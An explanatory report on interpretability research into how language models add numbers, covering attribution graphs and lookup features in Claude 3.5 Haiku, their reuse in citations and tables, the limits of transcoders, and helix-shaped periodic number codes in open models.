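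By the same reasoning, the model should answer 92 without the "ends in 9" features, because the remaining digit is 6 and 6 plus 6 is 12. It answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such number patterns, and the explanation for 98 may well be a coincidence. The experiment gives these features negative activations, which never occur in normal processing, so the model might produce a last digit that doesn't correspond to any sum. But both wrong answers are in the nineties, which is good evidence that the model can get the last digit wrong and still get the approximate size right.

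Suppressing the rough size features for the two input numbers weakened the rough lookup feature and the "near 92" feature but did not affect the last-digit path.

The researchers also suppressed features further along. Without the lookup feature for 6 and 9, the model's predictions spread over a range of about five numbers, which indicates how precise the size path is by itself. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so a range of five can contain at most one number ending in 5. Suppressing the feature for totals ending in 95 spread the predictions over a wider band. Ameisen and colleagues think this band may come from the "near 92" feature.

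Some of the agreement between the graph and these experiments is automatic. The researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, so suppressing a feature almost certainly weakens the features it feeds directly. A more informative test is whether the effect continues through later steps to the answer, as it did when suppressing "ends in 6" changed 95 to 98. The researchers also typically try the intervention over several ranges of layers and use the range with the largest effect. These results come from one sum, so we can't tell from them how often the same intervention would work on others.

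### What the model says about its method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 36+59 in one word, then asked how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to get 9. The researchers also computed the graph for the "95" in this conversation and found the same input, add, lookup and sum features as for the bare sum.

The explanation is partly right, since the model does seem to look up 6 plus 9. But the graph shows no step where the model carries a 1 and adds it to 3 and 5. Pruning removes a good deal from the graph, so such a step might have been left out, though the size path makes it unnecessary.

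Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, most of which describe the school method. Its method for producing the answer developed separately, as training adjusted the network to improve its predictions. Nothing in that process requires the explanation to match the computation. Asking a model how it adds is therefore no substitute for examining its activations.

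### The same connections in other sums

A graph for 36 + 59 shows only what happens on that prompt. To find out whether its parts also fit together in other sums, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to in the residual stream, and a decoder vector for each layer to which it contributes. The direct weight from feature s to a later feature t is

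weight = (sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers before t) · (t's encoder vector)

The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

All features share the same residual stream, so even unrelated features can have large weights between them. These weights don't affect what the model does if the features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. For addition, they dealt with it by keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums.

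The remaining weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect the features in the graph for 36 + 59 to a larger system. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 feeds the feature for totals ending in 95 and also those for totals ending in 15, 25, 35 and so on. Which of these becomes active presumably depends on the size features. In 16 + 19, for example, the same lookup feature could help produce 35. The feature for totals ending in 5 also receives input from other lookup features, such as the one for 7 and 8. The "add something ending in 9" feature feeds lookup features for 9 and 9 and for 0 and 9. On the size path, the "near 36 plus near 60" feature receives input from both "add something near 57" and "add something near 62".

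For the small 18-layer model, the researchers published a map of the weights between all 2,931 features that are prominent in two-digit addition. Most of these connections made sense to them given the operand plots of the two features they link. Addition suits this kind of analysis because most of the adding happens at a single token, and the weights leave out any influence that passes through attention. Outside addition, Ameisen and colleagues mostly found such weights hard to understand.

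### From a bag to a graph

Nikankin and colleagues had already found neurons that correspond to the add features and sum features. The lookup features connect the two, and the weights show which rules feed into which others. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as a move from a "Bag of Heuristics" to a "Graph of Heuristics". Simple rules about the inputs feed into more complex rules about the total, and several imprecise rules about the total combine into a more precise one.

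If neurons contribute to the answer independently, removing one should remove little beyond its own contribution, whereas in a graph, removing an early rule should also weaken the later rules that depend on it. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" feature, the features for totals ending in 5 and 95 also became weaker, as expected in a graph. A graph may also help explain why removing all the neurons for one heuristic in Llama3-8B only partly reduced accuracy, since other paths could still have supplied some of the information.

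Ameisen and colleagues still describe the models as using "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program". They regard the periodic code that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe as complementary to their own account, because the code concerns how the model represents numbers and their account concerns the steps by which it adds them. Some of the important features have operand plots similar to those of the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with waves. Others, such as those for totals that start with 9 or 95, don't fit a periodic description.

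## Do the same features add in tables, timings and journal citations?

The 10,000 sums behind the operand plots all had the form "calc: a+b=", so they can't show whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same features when it has to add in text without a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues looked into this in March 2025, concentrating on the lookup-table feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which helps produce the final 5 in 36 + 59 = 95.

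Lindsey and colleagues began with snippets of text that activate this feature. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the snippets come from public collections of documents and chat transcripts, and include both the texts that activate a feature most strongly and a sample of weaker cases. Many of the snippets for this feature were not arithmetic problems. On closer reading, Lindsey and colleagues often found a reason to expect a number ending in 5 that involved adding a 6 and a 9. They describe three examples.

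| Text | Number ending in 6 | Number ending in 9 | Next number | Intervention reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 36 | 59 | 95 | yes |
| Astronomical table | start at minute 6 | duration of about 39 minutes | 45 | no |
| Cost column | 26 thousand | about 9 thousand | 35 thousand | no |
| Journal citation | volume 36 | 1959, the year before the journal's founding | 1995 | yes |

### An astronomical table and a cost column

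The astronomical table is a poor scan in which some digits appear as letters. Each row gives a start and an end, which Lindsey and colleagues read as times. They could also be angles in degrees, minutes and seconds, but the arithmetic would be the same. The measurements just before the final row last 38 to 39 minutes. The final row starts at minute 6, and the feature is most active where the model has to predict the end minute, 45.

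The full entries are 6.45 and 45.34, which are 38.89 minutes apart. The table has no column for durations, so the model would have to infer this one from the three rows above, where the durations are 38.45, 38.59 and 38.74 minutes. Dropping the decimals would give 6 + 38 = 44, which is wrong. The model gets 45 only if it rounds the duration to 39 or accounts for the decimals in some other way.

A model could also get 45 by continuing the column of end times instead of adding across the row. Each end time is later in the hour than the one before by a growing amount, most recently about 29 minutes. The row above ends at minute 15, so the model could add 15 + 30, which contains no number ending in 6 or 9. The feature's activity suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds across the row at least in part, but only an intervention could show how much the prediction depends on that addition.

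The cost column in a table of a company's customers, revenue and costs over several months contains $8,970, $8,970, $17,940, $26,880 and $35,820. Lindsey and colleagues describe the last step as an increase of $8,970 from $26,880, but that would give $35,850. The document has an error one row earlier, where 17,940 + 8,970 should have been 26,910, so the last two increases are both $8,940.

None of this affects the leading 35, which is presumably what the feature helps to predict. In thousands, the calculation is 26 plus about 9, so the last digits are again 6 and 9. The model could also get 35 by multiplying, since the cost is roughly 30% of revenue throughout, and 30% of that month's revenue of $119,600 is $35,880. As with the astronomical table, the snippet shows that the feature is active when a sum would be useful, but not which calculation the model relies on.

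### The year of a journal volume

The citation, from a passage on making porous materials, gives stronger evidence. It lists volume 36 of *Polymer*, page 837, and then the year 1995. According to Lindsey and colleagues, citations are fairly common among the feature's snippets. The feature is active when the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9, which makes the year of publication end in 5.

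The attribution graph for this citation contains five features that the researchers recognised from the graphs for plain sums. In "36+59=", these features would receive information about two numbers in the prompt. The citation contains only one such number, the volume number. Two groups of features represent the other, the journal's founding year. One group responds to journals founded around 1960, and the other to journals founded in years ending in 0.

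So the model has an approximate size and a last digit for the founding year, just as it has for 59 in the plain sum. But the journal features represent a year ending in 0, while the lookup feature needs a number ending in 9. Presumably the connections between them correct for the difference of one, so "founded in a year ending in 0" has the same effect as "add something ending in 9".

A graph can't rule out that the model memorised the year of volume 36, so Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the addition lookup feature. The prediction changed, which should not have happened if the model had relied only on a memorised year.

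They also separated the feature's direct and indirect effects on the output. The direct effect is what the feature's own vectors add to the scores of possible next tokens. The indirect effect works through other features that take input from it. In the citation, the direct effect was weak, but the indirect effect through the sum and output features was strong enough to change the prediction. The model therefore seems to use later steps of the adding system in the citation, as well as the lookup step.

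In another experiment, the researchers replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the year should then end in 8, and the model's prediction did change from 1995 to 1998. This test is more demanding than suppression because it requires a particular wrong answer. Suppression might change the answer just by disturbing the model, but a disturbance would be unlikely to change the last digit to 8 and leave the rest of the year intact.

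This is evidence for the strongest of the three kinds of reuse that the report began with (a shared code, shared units and shared work). The same feature is active in the sum and the citation, and interventions on it change the last digit as addition predicts. However, the result comes from only one citation and one replacement. The same passage also cites volume 30 of the *Journal of Biomedical Materials Research*, from 1996, and volume 1 of *Tissue Engineering*, from 1995. If the model dates these by the same method, it should add 1966 + 30 and 1994 + 1, using lookup features for 6 and 0 and for 4 and 1. Experiments on such cases would show whether the method extends to other journals and digits.

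### When the sum is only an intermediate result

In the citation and the two tables, the model outputs the sum itself, but a sum is often only one step in a longer calculation. Lindsey and colleagues examined this with a line of Python code, "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with 27. If the features for 4 + 5 only promoted the answer 9, they would push the model towards a mistake.

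The graph indicates that these features have two opposing effects. By default, they make the output 9 more likely. When the context indicates that more steps follow, here a multiplication, they also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate result and lead to 27. The features that indicate this context respond to the type of expression, and Lindsey and colleagues think they favour some uses of the sum over others.

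This flexibility differs from that in the citation, which is unusual because the model has to supply one of the numbers from what it knows about the journal. In the code, both numbers are in the prompt, but the model uses their sum in an unusual way. A calendar question similarly requires the model to turn a total into the name of a month. Lindsey and colleagues say the graph is "suggestive of a general strategy", which is a fair description of evidence from a single prompt.

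### What the snippets leave out

Reading snippets can reveal unexpected uses of a feature, but it doesn't reliably show how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues write that there is "often" a reason to expect a 5 when the feature is active, but they give no percentage. Their method also starts from texts in which the feature is active, so it misses any text in which the model adds a 6 and a 9 without it. To measure the rate of reuse, researchers could collect citations, tables and timings that require this addition, then count how often the feature is active and how often suppressing it changes the answer.

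The matches could also be due to chance. A table of numbers usually contains several pairs that could produce the next entry, as the alternative calculations for the two tables show. A reader who already knows that the feature responds to 6 and 9 may notice the pair that fits and stop looking. The swap to 9 and 9 largely rules out chance for the citation, but Lindsey and colleagues report no such experiment for the tables.

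These results also don't explain how the model recognises that it should add. In the citation, it has to identify *Polymer* as a journal, recall roughly when the journal began and treat 36 as the volume number. In the astronomical table, it has to work out that the rows have similar durations. Lindsey and colleagues leave this question to future work. Their graphs are of limited help because they keep the attention patterns fixed.

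A later method fills some of this gap. An attention head computes a score for each pair of token positions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits this score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text about visiting Aunt Sally by repeating "Sally" after the second "Aunt". The researchers found that certain heads find the name partly through features for the names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed those features at "Sally" in the heads' attention calculation, the model predicted other typical aunts' names instead.

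The same approach could show which features make the model attend to 36 rather than 837 in the citation. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate attribution graphs, supports a related extension by OpenMOSS that adds attention features to graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

### How reliable are the features themselves?

The units in these experiments come from a trained imitation of the model, which brings further problems, including how to label them. Operand plots corrected an early mistake about what a lookup feature for 6 and 9 represents, but there are no such plots for citations or tables. The label is therefore based on plain sums, and the feature might respond to something slightly different in other contexts.

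Another problem is feature splitting, in which a transcoder divides what seems to be one concept among several narrower features. This happens often. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Larger transcoders tended to have less general features.

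Splitting could hide the reuse of addition features. The model might add 6 and 9 the same way in all citations, while the transcoder uses one feature for some journals and another for the rest. A comparison of feature lists would then underestimate how much the contexts share. Splitting also makes a feature active in sums, tables and citations more notable than it would be if transcoders usually produced broad features. But the researchers often group similar features by hand, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to study how well a mechanism generalises from one prompt to another.

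The transcoder also misses part of what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for their largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder and 11.5% for the 18-layer research model's, where zero would be a perfect match. The missing part appears in a graph as error terms, which have no inputs, so some of the addition could happen there without the graph showing how.

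The interventions are also coarse. A graph predicts a precise effect for every connection, but researchers usually change a whole group of features at once and check whether later groups become stronger or weaker. To test how accurate such predictions are, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in its corrected substitute. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

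These errors make the graph's path from the journal's founding year to the output less certain, but they don't cast doubt on the prediction of 1998, which came from the original model.

### Would a second transcoder contain the same feature?

A new transcoder trained for the same model from a different random starting point might not contain a lookup feature for 6 and 9. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, investigated how much transcoder features depend on such chance differences in training. They compared each feature in 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons of the model it was trained for.

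Shabalin and Piotrowski use the term "neuron features" for features that closely match a single neuron, both in what they respond to and in what they add to the residual stream. In the second half of Gemma 3 4B's layers, neuron features made up 7% of one transcoder's features but 53% of those active at a typical token. In the first half, they made up 22% of the active features.

Neuron features also tended to reappear when the researchers trained a transcoder again, while most other features did not. A lookup feature that doesn't correspond to a neuron would therefore probably not reappear. But the training method makes a large difference. Using transcoders with 262,000 features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that about 21,000 features recurred in a second run with a common method called TopK. About 67,000 recurred with another method, JumpReLU, and most of those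 did not match a neuron.

The Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder uses JumpReLU, which is mildly reassuring. But it is a cross-layer transcoder, and the retraining experiments used single-layer ones, so the comparison is loose. The most direct check would be to train a second transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku and repeat the citation experiment, but outside researchers can't do this because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

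### Evidence from open models

Interpretability researchers were asking whether models reuse mechanisms for handling numbers across contexts before attribution graphs were introduced. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible completion is a two-digit number greater than 11. They found MLP neurons that together make later years more likely and earlier years less likely. The task involves comparing numbers rather than adding them, but the study is an early example of researchers tracing a numerical mechanism to particular neurons in text other than sums.

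*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, returns to this task. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features for GPT-2 Small. Its researchers used the prompt about 1711 to select influential features, then measured each feature's direct effect on the output for about 100 starting years. They also read the text snippets that activated the features most strongly.

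Several features are active in more than one kind of text. One that promotes later years is also active just before the largest numbers in lists of prices, percentages and measurements. Another, which is unhelpful for this task because it promotes small numbers, is active in academic citations, legal documents and technical specifications. Other features are much narrower, such as one that affects the output only when the starting year is between 06 and 14, and another only when it is 11. These narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than a general rule for comparing numbers.

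Goodfire also found cases in which the snippets don't match the measured effects. Judging by its snippets, one influential feature seems to help the model choose the later of several years. But when measured, it strongly promotes years after 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. The researchers suggest that the measurement may miss ways in which features interact. The mismatch is a reason for caution about the astronomical table and the cost column, where the only evidence is snippets.

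Researchers have since applied attribution graphs to several other open models. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a review of this work. They reported that open versions of the method reproduced many of the original findings, though some components of the graphs made no sense and others were missing. By then, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

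Gemma-2-2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" through features for Texas and also through a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. Llama-3.2-1B has features for the ends of clauses, and these features influence how it continues an ambiguous sentence. These results support the method in general, but they don't test whether another model adds a volume number to a founding year. The review also notes that small models tend to have less interesting mechanisms than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

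For addition, the closest replication uses neurons instead of transcoder features. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and calculated how much individual neurons contributed to each answer. They looked for neurons whose contributions distinguish sums with a particular last digit from all other sums. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen sum with that digit has a higher contribution score than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and values near 1 or 0 indicate a strong relationship.

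For each of the ten last digits, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or above, or 0.1 or below. The best neuron for sums ending in 5 scored 0.995. A check using the same search for remainders after division by every number from 2 to 9 found almost nothing except one neuron that distinguishes odd from even sums and one related to multiples of 5. The neurons for the tens digit gave noisier results and may represent the approximate size of the sum instead.

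These results confirm that Llama, an open model, has counterparts to Claude 3.5 Haiku's sum features, and that they can be found without training a transcoder. The search covered only properties of the total, so it doesn't show whether Llama also has neurons for particular pairs such as 6 and 9.

The neurons' automatically generated descriptions hint at reuse. For one neuron that distinguishes sums ending in 7, the description is about years, such as 2017 and 1797, in texts about American presidents and historical timelines. Another neuron's description mentions dollar signs. Some of the neurons that matter in plain sums therefore seem to be active in ordinary text about dates and money too. But a neuron that makes a final 7 more likely could help the model predict any year ending in 7, including one it has memorised. Arora and colleagues didn't test these neurons outside plain sums, so the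 descriptions are at most evidence that the same neurons are active in both contexts.

Another problem with using transcoders to study addition is that they can "shatter" geometric structures in a model, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues have observed. Training encourages a transcoder to preserve information, but not the shape in which the model stores it. If the model represents numbers along a continuous curve, as Kantamneni and Tegmark propose, a transcoder may break the curve into many separate features, each covering a few combinations of inputs. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 could then be one fragment of a continuous number code that the model uses in both sums and citations.

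## Do different tasks and models share one periodic code for numbers?

Transcoders can break a continuous number code into fragments, so some researchers have looked for the code itself. In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number mostly as a set of angles on circles, plus a position on a straight line for its size. Other researchers have found similar patterns in models with very different designs. A model could use one such code for the numbers in sums, prices and dates, but it might still use different mechanisms to add them.

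### A number as a set of angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on every whole number from 0 to 360 and recorded the residual stream vector for each number after the first layer. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into regular waves, and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave of period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it follows the last digit. For numbers below 100, a vector's position along the direction in which the vectors varied most also increased almost linearly with the number.

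They therefore modelled the vector for a number a as

vector = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Linear regression fits the matrix C, which assigns each of the nine terms a direction in the residual stream. Each cosine and sine pair gives a point on a circle. One circle combined with a line makes a helix, and the researchers also call their version with four circles a helix. They included a period of 100 because the wave with that period was large and because people write numbers in base 10.

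The number 14 goes round the period-10 circle 1.4 times, so it stops 0.4 of a turn past the start, at 144°.

| Period | Turns for 14 | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 50.4° | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Short periods keep neighbouring numbers well apart. The numbers 14 and 15 are 180° apart on the period-2 circle and 72° apart on the period-5 circle, but only 3.6° apart on the period-100 circle, where a small error could make one look like the other. The short periods can't identify a number by themselves, since 14 has the same angle as 9 and 19 on the period-5 circle. All four angles repeat after 100, so 14 and 114 differ only in their position on the line.

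### Adding numbers by adding angles

With this code, a model can add two numbers by adding their angles. On the period-10 circle, 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. Their sum, 504°, is one full turn plus 144°, the angle for 14. On the period-100 circle, 21.6° + 28.8° = 50.4°, which is also the angle for 14. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm because hours on a clock face add the same way.

Neel Nanda and colleagues described the method in 2023, in one-layer transformers they trained only on modular addition, where the answer wraps around after a fixed number. They used 113, so 112 + 1 gives 0. A circle suits that task well, but ordinary sums don't wrap around, so it wasn't obvious that a language model would use circles for them.

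In the same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some of these small networks add in another way, which they named the Pizza algorithm. The two methods differ in how they get from two angles to their sum. A transformer can easily add two vectors, but this doesn't add their angles. Adding an arrow at 216° to one at 288° gives an arrow halfway between them, at 252°. The Clock algorithm instead multiplies the coordinates:

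cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

The Pizza algorithm starts from the halfway arrow and doubles its angle, which again gives 504° (2 × 252°). But the length of this arrow depends on the two numbers. On the period-10 circle, 1 and 6 are opposite, so their arrows cancel and leave no angle to double. So even tiny networks trained on the same task can share a circular code and use different methods of addition.

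### Replacing a number with its helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark modified activation patching to check whether language models use the helix. For the pair of prompts 14 + 8 and 30 + 8, for example, they would run the second prompt, replace the vector on "30" with the helix's approximation of the vector for 14, and measure how much the logit of 22 rises. They averaged the increase over 100 pairs of prompts.

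They compared the helix with the real vector for the first number and with two other approximations of the same size. One uses the nine principal components, the directions along which the vectors for different numbers vary most, and makes no assumption about shape. The other is a polynomial, which has no periodic terms. The results below are for GPT-J, using the best layer in each case.

| Task | Real vector | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
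|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix achieves 86% of the real vector's effect in addition, 95% in subtraction and only 66% in multiplication. The principal components do better than the helix in multiplication, division and the equation. In division, the polynomial does as well as the helix, so this test provides no evidence that the circles matter for that task. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that numbers may have structure that the helix does not capture.

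The table measures how much of the information that later layers need is in the helix. For addition and subtraction, the helix contains most of it, while multiplication by 1.5 seems to need something else as well. The table does not show that each task has developed the same code, because the vector on *a* is the same for a given number in all of the first five tasks. GPT-J processes text from left to right, so the vector on a token depends only on the text up to that point, and in these tasks the prompt is "Output ONLY a number." followed by *a* and then the operation.

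Several checks support the result for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any arbitrary pattern. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat the principal components on the other 20%. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream damaged performance about as much as removing the whole vector.

The helix for the first number also worked well in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark then looked for a helix representing the total at the equals sign. In some layers of GPT-J, this nine-term helix had a larger effect than 27 principal components. It had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, even though that model is the most accurate of the three at addition, getting 98% of sums right. They suspect that Llama's different type of MLP allows other methods, so their case for the Clock algorithm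 is strongest in GPT-J.

They also tested why a model would need circles when its code already includes a line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors and added numbers by adding positions along it. The line fitted very closely (R² = 0.997), but this method got less than 20% of sums with totals below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%. Small errors in position are enough to give a neighbouring number. Circles with short periods can correct these errors because neighbouring numbers are far apart on them.

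### Size and last digit in GPT-2-XL

Some of this evidence had appeared the year before in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93," and it then answered 99.74% of new questions correctly. When they decomposed each layer's scores for possible answers, they found waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, along with much longer ones.

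They then filtered out either the short waves (periods up to about 10) or the long ones from the outputs of the MLPs, the attention layers or both.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The long waves in the MLPs mainly supply the approximate size of the answer. Without them, the model was typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. The short waves in attention mainly supply the last digit, and without them the errors were smaller than 6. This split resembles the separate paths for size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It isn't universal, however, since in GPT-J the MLPs do most of the computation that produces the total.

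Zhou and colleagues also examined errors in models that had no extra training. Of GPT-J's wrong answers, 93% were off by a multiple of 10, as were all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. The researchers suggest that these models use Fourier features too. The errors are weak evidence for circles in particular, because any method that handles the last digit separately from the rest would produce the same errors.

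### Why different models have similar codes

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers, language models of other designs, and older word embeddings, which are fixed tables with one vector per word. The same peaks appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because writers favour round numbers, which makes the counts rise at regular intervals.

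A peak therefore doesn't prove that a model has a usable code for last digits. To test for one, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to recover a number's remainder from its embedding, the vector that a model assigns to a token before any processing. They scored the probes on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). Probes on a transformer with 300 million parameters scored 85 for remainders after division by 10. Probes on an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text scored no better than chance, even though the LSTM had a larger peak at period 10.

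A one-dimensional example, simplified from their proof, shows how this can happen. Place each number on a line at

position = last digit + B × number of complete tens

If B is 0.01, then 14, 24 and 94 are at 4.01, 4.02 and 4.09, and a probe can easily pick out the numbers ending in 4. If B is 100, then 14 is at 104, between 13 and 15, and 24 is far away at 204. In both cases, the numbers ending in 4 are on average one unit above those ending in 3, so the peaks at period 10 and its fractions have the same total strength. But when B is 100, no linear classifier can get more than 10.9% of last digits right for the numbers from 0 to 999.

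This weakens conclusions that rest on peaks alone, including some in the 2024 paper, whose four authors also worked on the new one. It doesn't affect the filtering results or the patching in GPT-J, because those experiments measured effects on answers.

To find out where the usable code comes from, Fu and colleagues altered the training text. When they replaced the numbers in each text with a sequence of numbers from other texts, the transformer's score for last digits fell from 85 to 29. When the model could use the words around a number but no other numbers, the score was 45. When they drew every number at random, with the original frequencies, the score fell to chance. The peaks remained after all these changes. So the models appear to learn the usable code from the words and other numbers that occur near each number, and since different models train on similar text, they end up with similar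 codes.

In eight existing models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, the scores for division by 2, 5 and 10 were all above 98. For division by 3, GPT-2 scored at chance but Llama-3-8B scored 99.8, although 3 is not among the periods of the helix. Yet Arora and colleagues searched the closely related Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found no clear neuron for division by 3 in the total of a sum, so the model seems to encode information that it makes little use of when adding.

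### Which findings depend on tokens?

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on only addition, and how the numbers were split into tokens made a large difference. Llama's tokenizer splits long numbers into blocks of up to three digits. In a nine-digit sum, each block of the answer is the sum of two blocks plus any carry, wrapping around at 1,000. For example, 700 + 500 gives the block 200 and a carry of 1. Networks trained on these sums consistently developed a usable code with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

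When the numbers and their totals were all below 1,000, each was a single token and nothing wrapped around. The probes stayed near chance, and the peaks varied from run to run. In one run, the network still learned to solve sums it hadn't seen in training, so a network can learn to add without this code. Language models such as Llama have the code even for single-token numbers because they can also learn it from ordinary text.

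The periods come from the way people write numbers. Networks trained on six-digit sums in base 15 developed codes for division by 3, 5 and 15 instead.

The parallel digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues described in August 2025 also depend partly on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Besides the Llama models, they tested OLMo 2 7B, which also treats a three-digit number as one token. Replacing the activations of one digit's group changed only that digit of the answer in 44% to 54% of additions and 53% to 64% of subtractions. Tokens can't explain this separation, because the model receives and outputs each number whole. But in Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, most MLP neurons in the later layers belong to the group for the next digit.

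A digit code and a helix are similar in that the angle on the period-10 circle encodes the last digit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal notation itself as a helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on. But a pure digit code represents the tens digit identically in 14 and 19, while the period-100 circle places 14 at 50.4° and 19 at 68.4°.

A model that adds 47 and 8 on the period-100 circle doesn't need a separate carry, because their angles, 169.2° and 28.8°, add up to 198°, the angle for 55. A method that adds each pair of digits separately needs an extra step to carry. The digit groups in Llama3-8B failed to pass on a carry, which looks more like digit-by-digit addition than rotation, but neurons outside the replaced group might have been tracking the size of the total.

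### Rotation and lookup

Ameisen and colleagues describe the lookup-table features in Claude 3.5 Haiku as essentially high-precision and low-precision versions of the Clock algorithm. The two accounts are therefore compatible, even though "lookup table" suggests stored answers rather than a geometric operation. The path for the last digit gives the same result as adding angles on a circle with period 10, and the path for size gives roughly the result of adding angles on a circle with a long period.

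The lookup features might supply the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. The Clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates, and a neuron that applies a threshold to a single sum of inputs can't do that directly. A set of features that each detect one pair of last digits could produce the same result. This is a conjecture, partly because the lookup features come from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the most detailed evidence for the Clock comes from GPT-J.

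A periodic code can't explain every feature. A feature for totals that start with 9 would respond to 9, 90 to 99, and 900 to 999. The ranges and the gaps between them both grow, so no wave of fixed period matches it. Ameisen and colleagues note that such features are consistent with the error left over when a helix replaces the real vector. They also acknowledge that some of their less important features, which are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, may be artefacts of the transcoder splitting up a periodic code.

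### Does counting characters use the same code?

Language models also keep track of quantities that the text never states as numbers. To predict where lines will end in text with a fixed line width, a model has to estimate how many characters the current line already contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

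The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. In the first three of these dimensions, the curve resembles a helix. The researchers then replaced the model's six-dimensional code for the current count with the average for another count, which changed whether the model predicted a line break.

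Despite the resemblance, the code for character count is probably separate from the number helix. The helix encodes last digits precisely, but probes for the character count had a typical error of about 5, so a period of 2 or 5 would be of little use for the count. The model also builds the two codes from different information. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the count from the lengths of the tokens in the line, while the code for a written number is present on the number's own token after the first layer.

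Gurnee and colleagues explain the rippling curve as an efficient way for a model to keep many ordered values distinct while using few dimensions. In their simulation, points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their near neighbours, repelled all others, and settled into such a curve. They also cite similar curves that others have found for colours, dates and years. Since colours have nothing to do with arithmetic, a helix-like shape is poor evidence that two quantities share a code. A better test would be to fit directions to written numbers and see whether moving along them changes the model's character count.

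The model's use of the count does resemble the Clock algorithm. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width, offset by a few characters. They then attend most strongly when the line is nearly full. Both tasks may therefore involve rotation, but here attention heads use it to compare two quantities, whereas in GPT-J mainly MLPs use it to add them.

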